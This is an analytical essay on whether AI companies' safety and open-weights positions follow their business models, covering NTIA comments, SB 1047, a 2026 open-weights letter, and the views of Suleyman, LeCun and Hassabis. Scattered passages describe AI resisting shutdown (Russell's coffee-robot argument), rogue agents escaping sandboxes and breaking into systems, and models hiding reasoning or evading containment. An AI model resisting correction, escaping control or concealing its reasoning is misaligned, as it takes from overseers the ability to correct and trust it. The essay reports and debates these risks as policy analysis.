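Meta made the boldest claim for openness, arguing that responsible open release generally reduces the risks of AI models because many outsiders look for faults and help fix them. It said closed models create "an illusion of security", since their weights can leak or be stolen. Meta admitted that it couldn't repair copies people had already downloaded, and that a determined and capable opponent could defeat every method it knew of for regaining control of them. But when the NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta named the risk that the United States would restrict open models while other countries promoted them.

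Meta also told the NTIA that publishing a model might not make business sense, because the next generation could cost more than $1 billion to train. It called its approach "not dogmatic", the same phrase Zuckerberg used in July 2026 when he announced a mix of open and closed models. Meta had allowed for the possibility of closed models more than two years before it sold access to any, which makes its later change look less like a reversal.

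Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) lists six ways in which publishing weights adds risk:

- Nobody can reliably withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.
- People can retrain it for malicious purposes, whatever the licence forbids.
- Someone can tamper with a shared model and so harm the organisations that build on it.
- The developer can't apply filters and other safeguards centrally.
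- Some abilities may become apparent only after release.
- Many separate releases may together create more risk than any one developer expects.

Google nevertheless thought that the benefits of many existing open models significantly outweighed the risks, and it had released its first Gemma models a month earlier. It was mainly concerned about future models, some of which it expected to justify a strong presumption against publishing their weights. It suggested that before releasing the weights of their most capable models, developers might have to offer them through an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". In a footnote, it warned the Commerce Department against restricting releases before anyone had defined the dangerous cases precisely.

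Microsoft (2024) took a position between Meta's and Google's. It recommended judging each model by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do, and releasing models in phases if wide distribution would make a danger worse. It preferred voluntary frameworks and international standards, and said that regulating open-source development directly would probably hamper research. However, for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it said a government could require a licence for "the model or the environment running it".

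The phrase about the environment resembles Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres, but it covered far fewer models. This suggests that Microsoft's retreat from licensing had begun by March 2024. Biden was still president then and Microsoft had not yet invested in Anthropic, so neither the change of administration nor that investment can explain how the retreat began. However, Microsoft was already selling Llama 2 and Mistral's models on Azure, which gave it an interest in open weights. It may also have seen no need to repeat its whole plan in an inquiry about one kind of model.

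OpenAI (2024) wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed models, though we might expect a company that sold access to closed models to be the harshest critic of open ones. It did give a strong example in favour of hosting. With Microsoft, it had stopped state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. Its main proposal was that developers should assess the catastrophic risks of any model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. It didn't think developers of cheaper models should have to do this, because the cost could discourage innovation.

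The table compares the four companies on the same points.

| Point | Meta | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are open weights riskier? | Generally safer, though harder to repair | Yes, in six ways, but many current models are worth the risk | It depends on the model and how widely it spreads | Harder to protect from misuse, but this matters little for current models |
| Should anyone restrict them? | The government should keep limits to a minimum | Developers should presume against publishing some future models | The government might license models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | Developers should reduce any high risk before release |
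| Who is responsible for misuse? | Mainly those who put the model to use | Usually the company closest to the end use | Whoever runs downloaded weights; host and customer share responsibility for a hosted model | No view on liability |
| What should government do? | Set common standards and fund its AI Safety Institute | Help to set danger thresholds and fund research | Promote voluntary frameworks and use its buying power | Improve the science of testing and society's defences |

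### Scoring the answers

Each of the five commercial mechanisms gives one prediction for Meta as an advertising company, one for Microsoft as a cloud seller and one for Google as a search company, for a total of 15. In the next table, a *hit* means the company's answer matched the prediction, and a *miss* means the answer contradicted it. *Undecided* means the answer matched only in part or the company said too little to judge.

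| Mechanism | Meta (advertising) | Microsoft (cloud) | Google (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a complement cheap | Hit: calls open release safer and publishes its best model | Hit: welcomes open and closed models | Hit: urges caution about the strongest models and publishes small ones |
| Raising rivals' costs | Miss: calls it too early to require particular tests | Undecided: mentions licensed servers, but only for the most dangerous models | Undecided: wants demanding tests for open weights, but not for AI answer services |
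| Bootleggers and Baptists | Hit: co-founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI | Miss: sides with open-source groups rather than campaigners for controlled access | Undecided: urges caution, but mostly through industry bodies |
| Selection and motivated belief | Hit: names US restrictions as the most severe risk | Undecided: says little about a few firms controlling AI | Miss: describes the benefits of open models at length |
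| Customers who pay for safety | Undecided: covers offensive content and privacy, but also weapons | Undecided: covers risks to business customers, but also weapons | Undecided: covers false and toxic answers, but also weapons and hacking |

The business-model thesis has five hits, three misses and seven undecided cases. Depending on how the undecided cases are resolved, it could have anywhere from 5 to 12 hits out of 15. That range is too wide to settle much, and another reader could reasonably score several cells differently. Customers' willingness to pay for safety doesn't help test the thesis here, because all three companies discussed both everyday failures and catastrophes.

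The theory that companies try to make complements to their products cheap has the best record, with a correct prediction for each company. But anyone applying it now already knows that Meta published Llama and Google kept Gemini closed, which makes it easier to choose predictions that succeed.

Google's suggestion of an API-only period was scored as undecided, but it would have affected Google and Meta very differently. Suppose a model stays near the frontier for a year and its developer has to host it for the first six months. Google already sold access through an API, so it would have lost almost nothing from the delay. Meta had no paid API in 2024. It would have had to build one, and would have lost half the year in which outside developers might have adopted its model. The suggestion therefore fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, though the prediction took a different form. There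 is also a good safety reason for the suggestion, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong. And Google offered it as a possible guideline while warning against early restrictions, which counts against reading it as an attempt to burden a competitor.

Meta and Microsoft disagreed over a rule that would have applied to only one of them. In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were, as banks do. Meta pointed the NTIA to earlier warnings that such duties could harm the US economy. Meta didn't rent out servers, so it would not have had to do the checks. But cloud companies hosted Llama, and higher costs for them would have made Llama more expensive to use. We would expect this objection from a company trying to keep a complement to its product cheap, although Meta may just have opposed regulation in general.

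### How much can three companies show?

The predictions about complements also imply that an advertising company should be the most favourable to open weights, followed by a cloud seller and then a search company. The answers came in that order, with Meta first, Microsoft second and Google third. Three companies have six possible orders, so this one would come up by chance one time in six. Even if the thesis guaranteed this order, the match would multiply the odds in its favour by only six.

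A fourth company would help a lot, because four companies can be ordered in 24 ways and a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But OpenAI can't be the fourth, because economic theory doesn't clearly predict how open a seller of hosted models wants the industry to be. We also can't treat the 15 cells of the table as 15 separate tests, since a company that likes open weights for any reason, commercial or not, will tend to score the same way in several rows. Meta, Microsoft and Google also had different leaders and research traditions, which could have produced the same order.

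Many companies in other businesses also answered the inquiry. According to the Open Source Initiative, Uber, which uses AI models in its services, wanted the government to promote widely available weights. The chipmaker Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the start-up investor Y Combinator wanted the same, in various ways. Databricks, which sells a platform for data and AI, wanted open weights allowed even at the frontier. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the NTIA to be wary of claims about the risks of open models, especially claims from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. All of these companies stood to gain from cheap models, so their answers fit the thesis.

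However, the Open Source Initiative campaigns for open source and picked the comments it found compelling, so its list is not a fair sample. A better test would take a random sample of the 332 comments, remove the names and have several people code each comment before anyone looks up how its author makes money.

The companies agreed most on who should be responsible for misuse. Meta wanted policy to focus on how people use a model. Google thought the company closest to the end use should usually be liable, and Databricks wanted duties to fall on whoever deploys a model. Microsoft wrote that people who run downloaded weights take on responsibility for them. All four developed models, so a rule making developers liable for other people's misuse would have burdened them all.

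Their argument was reasonable, because a developer can't see what happens to a downloaded model, while a bank that builds a chatbot on it can. But the person closest to the end use may be a criminal, or a start-up too poor to pay for the damage. This agreement supports the general idea that companies resist rules that would cost them money, but not the narrower claim that advertising, cloud and search lead to different doctrines.

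NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could all accept that position, which suggests that they differed less in practice than in tone.

### California's SB 1047

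Answering the NTIA placed no duties on companies, but California's Senate Bill 1047 would have. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down the copies they controlled and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

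Meta, Google and OpenAI objected to the bill in letters. Meta warned that it would discourage open release, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks instead of the states. Chamber of Progress, a trade association with funding from Amazon, Google and Meta, also opposed it. These companies earned their money from advertising, search, cloud services, retail and chatbot subscriptions, so we can learn little about any one business model from their opposition. The simplest explanation is that developers of the largest models would all have had to pay to comply. Meta had an extra reason to object, since a developer that has published its weights can do little about dangerous versions other people make.

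Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July, including weaker powers for the state to act before harm had occurred, and lawmakers adopted several of them. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although his company xAI was building models of the same size. Newsom vetoed it in September.

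OpenAI and Anthropic had very similar commercial positions in 2024. Both sold access to closed models and relied on large cloud companies for money and computing power. Yet OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic cautiously favoured it, a result that refutes the strong version of the thesis. Anthropic already had a written safety policy much like the one the bill required, so the bill might have demanded little change from it. That does not by itself explain Anthropic's support, because OpenAI and Google had published such policies too and still objected.

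### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. It suggested topics rather than asking numbered questions, so companies had more freedom to write about what suited them. Their answers are harder to score as a result, but what they chose to ask for is informative.

IBM (2025) urged the government to speed up the adoption of American open-source AI and wrote that openness "has always been a force for improving safety and security". This doctrine suits IBM's business, since it sells software and services built around open-source technology and publishes its own models. OpenAI described DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose free models competed with OpenAI's, as state-controlled and proposed bans on some Chinese models. This position also suited OpenAI's business, though many people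 with no commercial stake shared its worry about China.

Anthropic wanted stricter export controls on advanced chips, while Google complained that the existing rules overburdened American cloud companies. Their businesses explain this disagreement well. The rules limited where Google could build and sell cloud services, but Anthropic had no cloud to sell, and its Chinese rivals needed the chips. Google owned part of Anthropic, but its own cloud business evidently mattered more.

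As in California, companies with different businesses took the same side when a rule threatened them all. Meta, Google and OpenAI each argued for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Google and OpenAI also asked the federal government to override the growing number of state AI laws.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The question came up again in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials discussed restricting Chinese models, and SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could sanction the labs that made them. On July 24, companies and other organisations published a letter defending open weights.

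PPC Land counted 77 signatories to the letter and named 29 of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia and the delivery company DoorDash. Amazon wasn't named, but it could have signed. The signatories accepted that nobody can control weights after release. They argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concluded that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

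Google and OpenAI don't fit the simple thesis here, because both earned far more from closed models than from open ones. Google's signature is especially striking after its six warnings to the NTIA. But signing required little of either company. The letter asked the government to give researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and avoid premature restrictions. It didn't commit anyone to publishing a model, so Google could sign and still keep Gemini's weights private. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), both companies abstained at first and joined only over the following weekend, perhaps because staying out had begun to look bad.

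An advertising company, a cloud seller, a search company, a chipmaker and a delivery service all signed the same statement, so we can't use their signatures to work out which business leads to which doctrine. The refusals to sign are more useful evidence. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, and Axios reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

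Anthropic replied on July 27 in a post by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that such models widen access and give customers more control. But he doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wanted governments to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and to judge from the results whether open ones are more dangerous.

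Sacks's accusation explains some of Anthropic's policies better than others:

- Anthropic wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which clearly suits a company that sells access to a leading model. Quartz (2026) reported that a month earlier it had accused Alibaba, in a letter to the US Senate, of "the largest known distillation attack" against it.
- It wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. That would slow its Chinese competitors, and most of the cost would fall on chip sellers such as Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter.
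- It wanted mandatory tests for the most capable models, which would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. Developers of weaker models, including start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
- It opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, although Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

The last position is the hardest to explain by self-interest, unless Anthropic thought a ban was unlikely or that supporting one would drive away customers. Its refusal to sign is also hard to explain by closed-model revenue, because OpenAI and Google had such revenue and signed. Anthropic did depend on closed models more than either of them, since Google had other large businesses and both companies had published some weights. A defender of the thesis could reasonably point to that difference, but nobody did so before the letter appeared.

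The two sides were closer on distillation than their argument suggested. The signatories warned lawmakers not to confuse an ordinary technique with theft, and proposed targeted legal action against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models. Amodei wrote that he supported the same remedy. Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two weeks later went well beyond the letter Meta had signed. A letter acceptable to 77 organisations will tend to leave out claims that suit only a few of them, so joint letters probably understate how far doctrines follow individual interests.

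### What companies do out of public view

Public comments and letters are only part of lobbying. According to PPC Land's summary of an Axios report, an unnamed source said that top AI labs or their allies asked the government every few months to ban open-source models. If that is true, at least one lab was privately asking for something that none of them would defend in public. But the source didn't name a lab, so we can't count the claim against any particular company.

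In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about *regulatory capture*, in which policy comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. Fifteen of the experts described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 control over information. They mainly feared that such influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Because the interviews record what experts believed, they can't be used to measure how often companies got their way. The researchers also didn't compare advertising companies with cloud sellers.

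Companies can influence policy before a government writes its questions, so a comparison of public comments can miss some of their influence. The NTIA asked how to manage the risks of publishing powerful models. It didn't ask whether companies should build such models at all, a question on which Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had the same commercial interest. Biden's order set the inquiry's subject, and nothing suggests that the companies kept that question out. But comparing their answers will still miss any interests they share.

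## Do leaders' own beliefs explain what business interest cannot?

Executives who change employers help separate the influence of leaders' beliefs from that of their companies' interests. If business interest determines their views on safety, those views should change when their jobs do. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, have both changed employers. Demis Hassabis stayed in charge of DeepMind while Google bought it and changed its purpose.

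### What Suleyman argued before he joined Microsoft

Suleyman founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010. He left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. In September 2023 he and Michael Bhaskar published *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI and synthetic biology. Microsoft hired him six months later.

Suleyman argued in the book that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and that their inventors can't control what follows. A passage reproduced by Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, compares the inventors of the atomic bomb, who couldn't prevent a nuclear war, with Henry Ford, who couldn't prevent car accidents. According to NDU Press (2025), Suleyman identified four features that make the new technologies especially hard to contain. In each case it is easy to see why:

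- They have general uses, so a ban on the harmful ones would also block many good ones.
- They improve very quickly, so rules go out of date.
- They have asymmetric effects, meaning that a small group can do enormous harm.
- They are increasingly autonomous, so even a careful user may lose control.

Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* describes the three responses he considered. He thought halting progress was neither feasible nor desirable, because people need new technology, and unrestricted progress was too dangerous, which left containment. His ten steps towards it start with technical safety research and audits, move on to control of scarce inputs such as advanced chips, and end with regulation, treaties and public movements.

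The chapter titles run from "Containment Is Not Possible" to "Containment Must Be Possible" and then to the ten steps, as noted in Issues in Science and Technology. The move from the first title to the second is the weak point of the argument, because showing that people need containment doesn't show that it is possible. The NDU reviewers accepted his account of the problem but thought he relied too heavily on the nation-state to solve it.

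Suleyman had a commercial interest in what he wrote. Inflection kept its model private, so limits on publishing powerful models would have burdened competitors such as Meta. Microsoft had also already invested in Inflection. But he had worried about control of AI long before he founded Inflection. By his own account, he pressed for an ethics board when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

### Nine days after a new contract

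Suleyman had little freedom to build advanced AI during his first 19 months at Microsoft. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the company's contract with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. The contract also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, which covered only the use of OpenAI's research to develop AGI.

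Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on October 28, 2025. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Limits on computing still applied if it used OpenAI's intellectual property, but they were far above the size of any leading model at the time. Microsoft kept its stake in OpenAI and had rights to its models until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

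On November 6, Suleyman announced a team to build what he called *humanist superintelligence*. The contract is by far the best explanation for the timing, and it also helps explain the ambition. In April 2025 he had told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to play "a very tight second" to the leading developers, citing the cost of frontier models. By November he wanted his team to work at the absolute frontier. His beliefs about containment did not particularly support either position. But he also told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been working towards self-sufficiency in AI for about a year, so the contract probably allowed the company to pursue an ambition it already had.

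The contract doesn't explain the content of the programme nearly as well. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, by Suleyman, has a section headed "Containment is necessary". Suleyman distinguished containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do both permanently with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He wrote that nobody he had met could say convincingly how to guarantee this. The agreement with OpenAI didn't require him to admit that, and he had some reason to leave it out because he was recruiting researchers for a superintelligence team.

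He proposed building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, and restricting their autonomy. A system that can only diagnose diseases has fewer ways to escape control than one that can do anything. As an example, he cited a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. He had been interested in medicine since at least 2016, when he started DeepMind's health work.

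This solution also suited Microsoft. In the book, containment was mainly something that governments and societies would do to a technology, but in the 2025 programme it became partly a way of designing products, which Microsoft could sell. The programme also made an exception where Microsoft's business needed one. The first application Suleyman listed was a very general product, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, act and be productive, and Microsoft already sold one called Copilot.

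He described the pace of development differently to different interviewers. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission". He told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, who wanted faster development and less regulation, was "totally right" that America should accelerate. Both remarks fit his stated rule of going as fast as possible without causing harm. The rule doesn't specify who decides when harm is too likely, and in 2025 Microsoft mostly made that decision.

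### A harder line in 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again in April 2026. Under the October terms, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until an expert panel confirmed that AGI had arrived, so Microsoft stood to lose money if the panel did so. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would now continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap. If the risk of losing this revenue had been discouraging Microsoft's executives from describing AI as extremely powerful, we would expect them to describe it that way more often after April.

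Suleyman did become more outspoken, but the contract is a poor explanation. On September 14, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had been working on it for five to six months. The work would therefore have begun shortly before the April announcement, although the contract talks may have been under way by then. It would also have begun well before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September and several other leaders joined him. Microsoft may have timed the publication to fit that debate, but it didn't write the code in response to it.

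*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is 37 pages long and will guide model development from 2027. The code forbids Microsoft's models to resist correction or shutdown and requires them to communicate in ways people can understand. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that the models may not hide their reasoning. These are containment rules in Suleyman's sense because they concern people's power over the system more than its values.

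| | *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Humanist superintelligence (November 2025) | Statements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Powerful technology spreads beyond anyone's control | A system keeps improving itself until people can't control it | Models that people can't reliably control, including ones that believe they have rights |
| Main remedy | Ten steps, with strong governments at the centre | Systems for particular fields, with limited autonomy | A code of conduct, and disclosure of models' abilities to third parties |
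| Pace | Halting progress is neither feasible nor desirable | Accelerate, but avoid harm first | Stop if a model can't be aligned |

Suleyman feared losing control of AI throughout, but he changed his mind about how soon it mattered. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that AI pursuing its own goals wasn't a problem with current language models and would become a legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve years. Three years later, he treated it as a present concern. The reason he gave in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) was unrelated to Microsoft's income. He said that models that once struggled to write a coherent sentence could now write flawless code and break into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents had recently done at Hugging Face.

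He also told Herrera that an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction was "not really a helpful frame". In 2023, when he ran Inflection, he had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. He may still have worried about that risk while rejecting the estimate, but he had become less willing to discuss the danger in those terms. This change suits a company whose customers want to hear that AI is controllable.

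Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic over *model welfare*, the idea that an AI system's own interests might matter morally, is the hardest of his positions to attribute to either belief or business interest. He argued in September 2026 that Anthropic was training Claude to expect that it might be conscious, and that an AI which thought its rights were under attack could become impossible to control. Microsoft had commercial reasons to welcome this argument. It sells models that compete with Claude, and it would lose control over some of its most valuable property if the law ever recognised AI systems as persons. In June, Suleyman had also said he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft paid Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). But Microsoft owned part of Anthropic, so an attack on Anthropic's main product could have cost Microsoft money.

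The timing suggests that Suleyman's belief is sincere. He wrote that "we must build AI for people; not to be a digital person" in an August 2025 essay (quoted in Willison, 2025), before Microsoft's new contract with OpenAI and its investment in Anthropic. But he had already worked at Microsoft for more than a year, and unlike his belief in containment, this one has no clear record from before he took the job.

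On November 30, 2026, he told Axios that "if we can’t align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). His book had dismissed a halt to technology in general, but he now accepted one for any system that can't be aligned. He could have held both views in 2023 without contradiction, but he had less reason then to stress the second. This position hasn't hurt Microsoft's business so far, because the company hasn't announced that any of its models can't be aligned.

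### LeCun before, during and after Meta

LeCun joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory. He has said he took the job on condition that the laboratory publish its work. Earlier that year he had helped start a conference at which anyone could read the submitted papers and their reviews. His preference for open research therefore predates his job at Facebook, and it predates Llama by almost ten years. But publishing a scientific paper is much less risky than publishing the weights of a powerful model, so the early record supports only part of his later position.

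In a 2019 *Scientific American* article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he explained why he doubted that AI would threaten humanity. They argued that people wrongly connect intelligence with a wish to dominate. In their view, humans want power because they evolved as social animals that competed for status, and a machine would have that drive only if somebody built it in.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a machine could resist its owners without wanting power. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they found them. They disagreed about whether the early mistakes will be visible and small enough to correct, and neither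 side's answer depends on how Facebook sold advertisements.

Facebook had little to gain from the argument in 2019. It had no leading chatbot, and no government was about to restrict its models. LeCun had worked there for six years, so we can't exclude the company's influence, but his doubts didn't begin as a defence of Llama. He also said things that were awkward for Meta. While the company was spending billions of dollars on large language models, he told students to work on something else, saying that such models would never reach human-level intelligence.

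LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started AMI. The company builds *world models*, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers test software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A leak explains how an agent got out but not why it used the opening, so Russell's objection still applies.

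LeCun thus kept his beliefs after he stopped drawing a salary from Meta and no longer had any duty to defend its models. The move to AMI is a better test of his views on extinction than of his views on language models, since AMI benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. He already considered his approach safe when he had no company to promote, which weakens the objection that a founder will always call his own technology safe.

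Meta also kept supporting wide distribution after LeCun left, because Zuckerberg shared that position and stayed. The two men supported similar policies for different reasons. LeCun thinks today's methods can't produce superintelligence, while Zuckerberg assumed in an August 2026 essay that it is coming and warned against letting one organisation control it. Holmes notes in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* that when other leaders called for a slowdown that September, Zuckerberg subtly disagreed. Since Meta kept the policy after losing its best-known defender and his main argument for it, either Zuckerberg's beliefs or the company's interests must explain it, but we can't separate the two because he also controls the company.

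### Hassabis under Google

Hassabis and Legg worried about advanced AI before Google bought their company. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that when Elon Musk described Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth, Hassabis answered that AI would follow people there. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it reportedly agreed to create an ethics board and keep the lab's technology out of military use.

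For years DeepMind was a research laboratory that lost money. Then, in April 2023, Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and asked Hassabis to build the models that became Gemini. He warned about catastrophic risks both before and after the merger. DeepMind's business changed while its leader stayed, so this is close to a test of the business-model thesis, and the thesis doesn't predict that his warnings would continue.

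Google's interests show more clearly in how far Hassabis could act on his beliefs. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused DeepMind's long-standing request for a more independent legal structure. In February 2025, Hassabis helped announce the end of Google's promise on weapons, eleven years after he had reportedly made a similar restriction a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google. He may have changed his mind about what democracies need to defend themselves. But Google dropped the restriction that stood in the way of government contracts, while his concern about catastrophe, which limited Google's business much less, remained.

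In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more scientific work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. His belief in caution influenced the kind of risk that Google's later safety framework covers, but it didn't decide when Google would release a chatbot.

### Who signed the extinction statement?

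In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The table shows how the best-known leaders of the four large companies responded.

| Company | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Demis Hassabis; Shane Legg; James Manyika | Sundar Pichai |
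| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | Satya Nadella |
| Meta | None | Mark Zuckerberg; Yann LeCun |
| Amazon | None | Andy Jassy |

A leader's employer predicts quite well whether they signed, but the company's business model doesn't. Microsoft and Amazon both sell cloud services, but only Microsoft had leaders who signed. None of the four chief executives, who answer most directly for their companies' income, signed. Most of those who did were scientists and technologists, so a leader's profession may matter as much as their company.

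Some signatories had reasons for signing that predate their jobs. Hassabis and Legg had held their views for over a decade. Horvitz, by contrast, changed his mind without changing employers. He told the BBC in January 2015 that he didn't think people would lose control of AI. By 2023 Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, which might have influenced him, but he had also spent months testing GPT-4 before its release, and surprising results would have given him a good reason to revise his forecast.

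LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed. Bengio worked at a university. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted responsibly. His explanation supports the weak version of the business-model thesis. It also means a list of signatures will miss people who agreed but kept quiet.

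The statement is a poor guide to doctrine in any case, because it proposes no remedy. In October 2023 LeCun accused Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of spreading fear to obtain rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Even if LeCun was right about the effect of such rules, Hassabis's fear predates any use of it to obtain them.

### Did the companies choose the beliefs?

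A defender of the business-model thesis can accept all of this and reply that companies hire leaders whose beliefs, even if sincere, already suit the business. Microsoft's managers could read *The Coming Wave* before they hired Suleyman, and a company that rents out secure servers has no reason to object to an executive who wants powerful AI kept under control.

One appointment is weak evidence that a company chooses leaders for their beliefs. Suppose that half the people qualified for Suleyman's job favour containment. A company that ignored candidates' views would hire such a person half the time, and a company that insisted on containment would always do so, so hiring one only doubles the odds that the company insisted. Microsoft also put Suleyman in charge of consumer products such as Copilot and hired most of Inflection's staff, which suggests that it wanted people who could build a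 chatbot rather than a leader who favoured containment. Google's purchase of DeepMind looks similar, since Google accepted conditions that it would presumably have preferred to avoid.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have chosen its top leaders for a single doctrine, either. Nadella worries much less than Suleyman about misbehaving agents, though Bishop reports that Nadella, too, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September 2026. A company whose leaders differ in this way can emphasize whichever view suits its needs at the time.

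Leaders' beliefs can also shape the business. LeCun's laboratory had published its research for nine years before the first Llama, and this habit probably made it easier for Meta to publish a model. Zuckerberg made his commercial case for openness later. Albergotti reported that Microsoft's new team would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman's beliefs will have cost Microsoft sales if customers then choose more autonomous models from competitors, but they will look like a marketing plan in hindsight if customers prefer the controllable ones.

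Records of whom a company considered and rejected for a job would be the most direct evidence of selection, but outsiders rarely see them. Departures are easier to observe. If Suleyman left and Microsoft's next AI chief also advocated containment, that would suggest the company wanted the doctrine, especially if the successor had shown no interest in it before. If Microsoft instead dropped containment and Suleyman kept advocating it at a company that published its best models, that would suggest the doctrine was his own.

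A conflict between belief and income would be even more informative. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports Suleyman's promise to halt any system that threatens to escape control. From 2027, outsiders can hold him to Microsoft's code. If a profitable model resisted shutdown in testing, Microsoft would have to choose between halting it and selling it, and we would learn more from that choice than from anything Suleyman has written.

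## Does a company's place in the race explain openness better than its business model?

Google launched Bard after falling behind ChatGPT, which suggests that a company's rank can affect how much risk it accepts. The *race-position hypothesis* applies this to openness. It is the idea that trailing developers publish their weights and praise openness, while those in the lead withhold their weights and stress danger.

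Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, even by accident, so the larger estimate may be closer to the truth. But the gap doesn't explain why the leading developers keep their weights private. They all sell access to their models, so the business-model thesis also predicts this secrecy.

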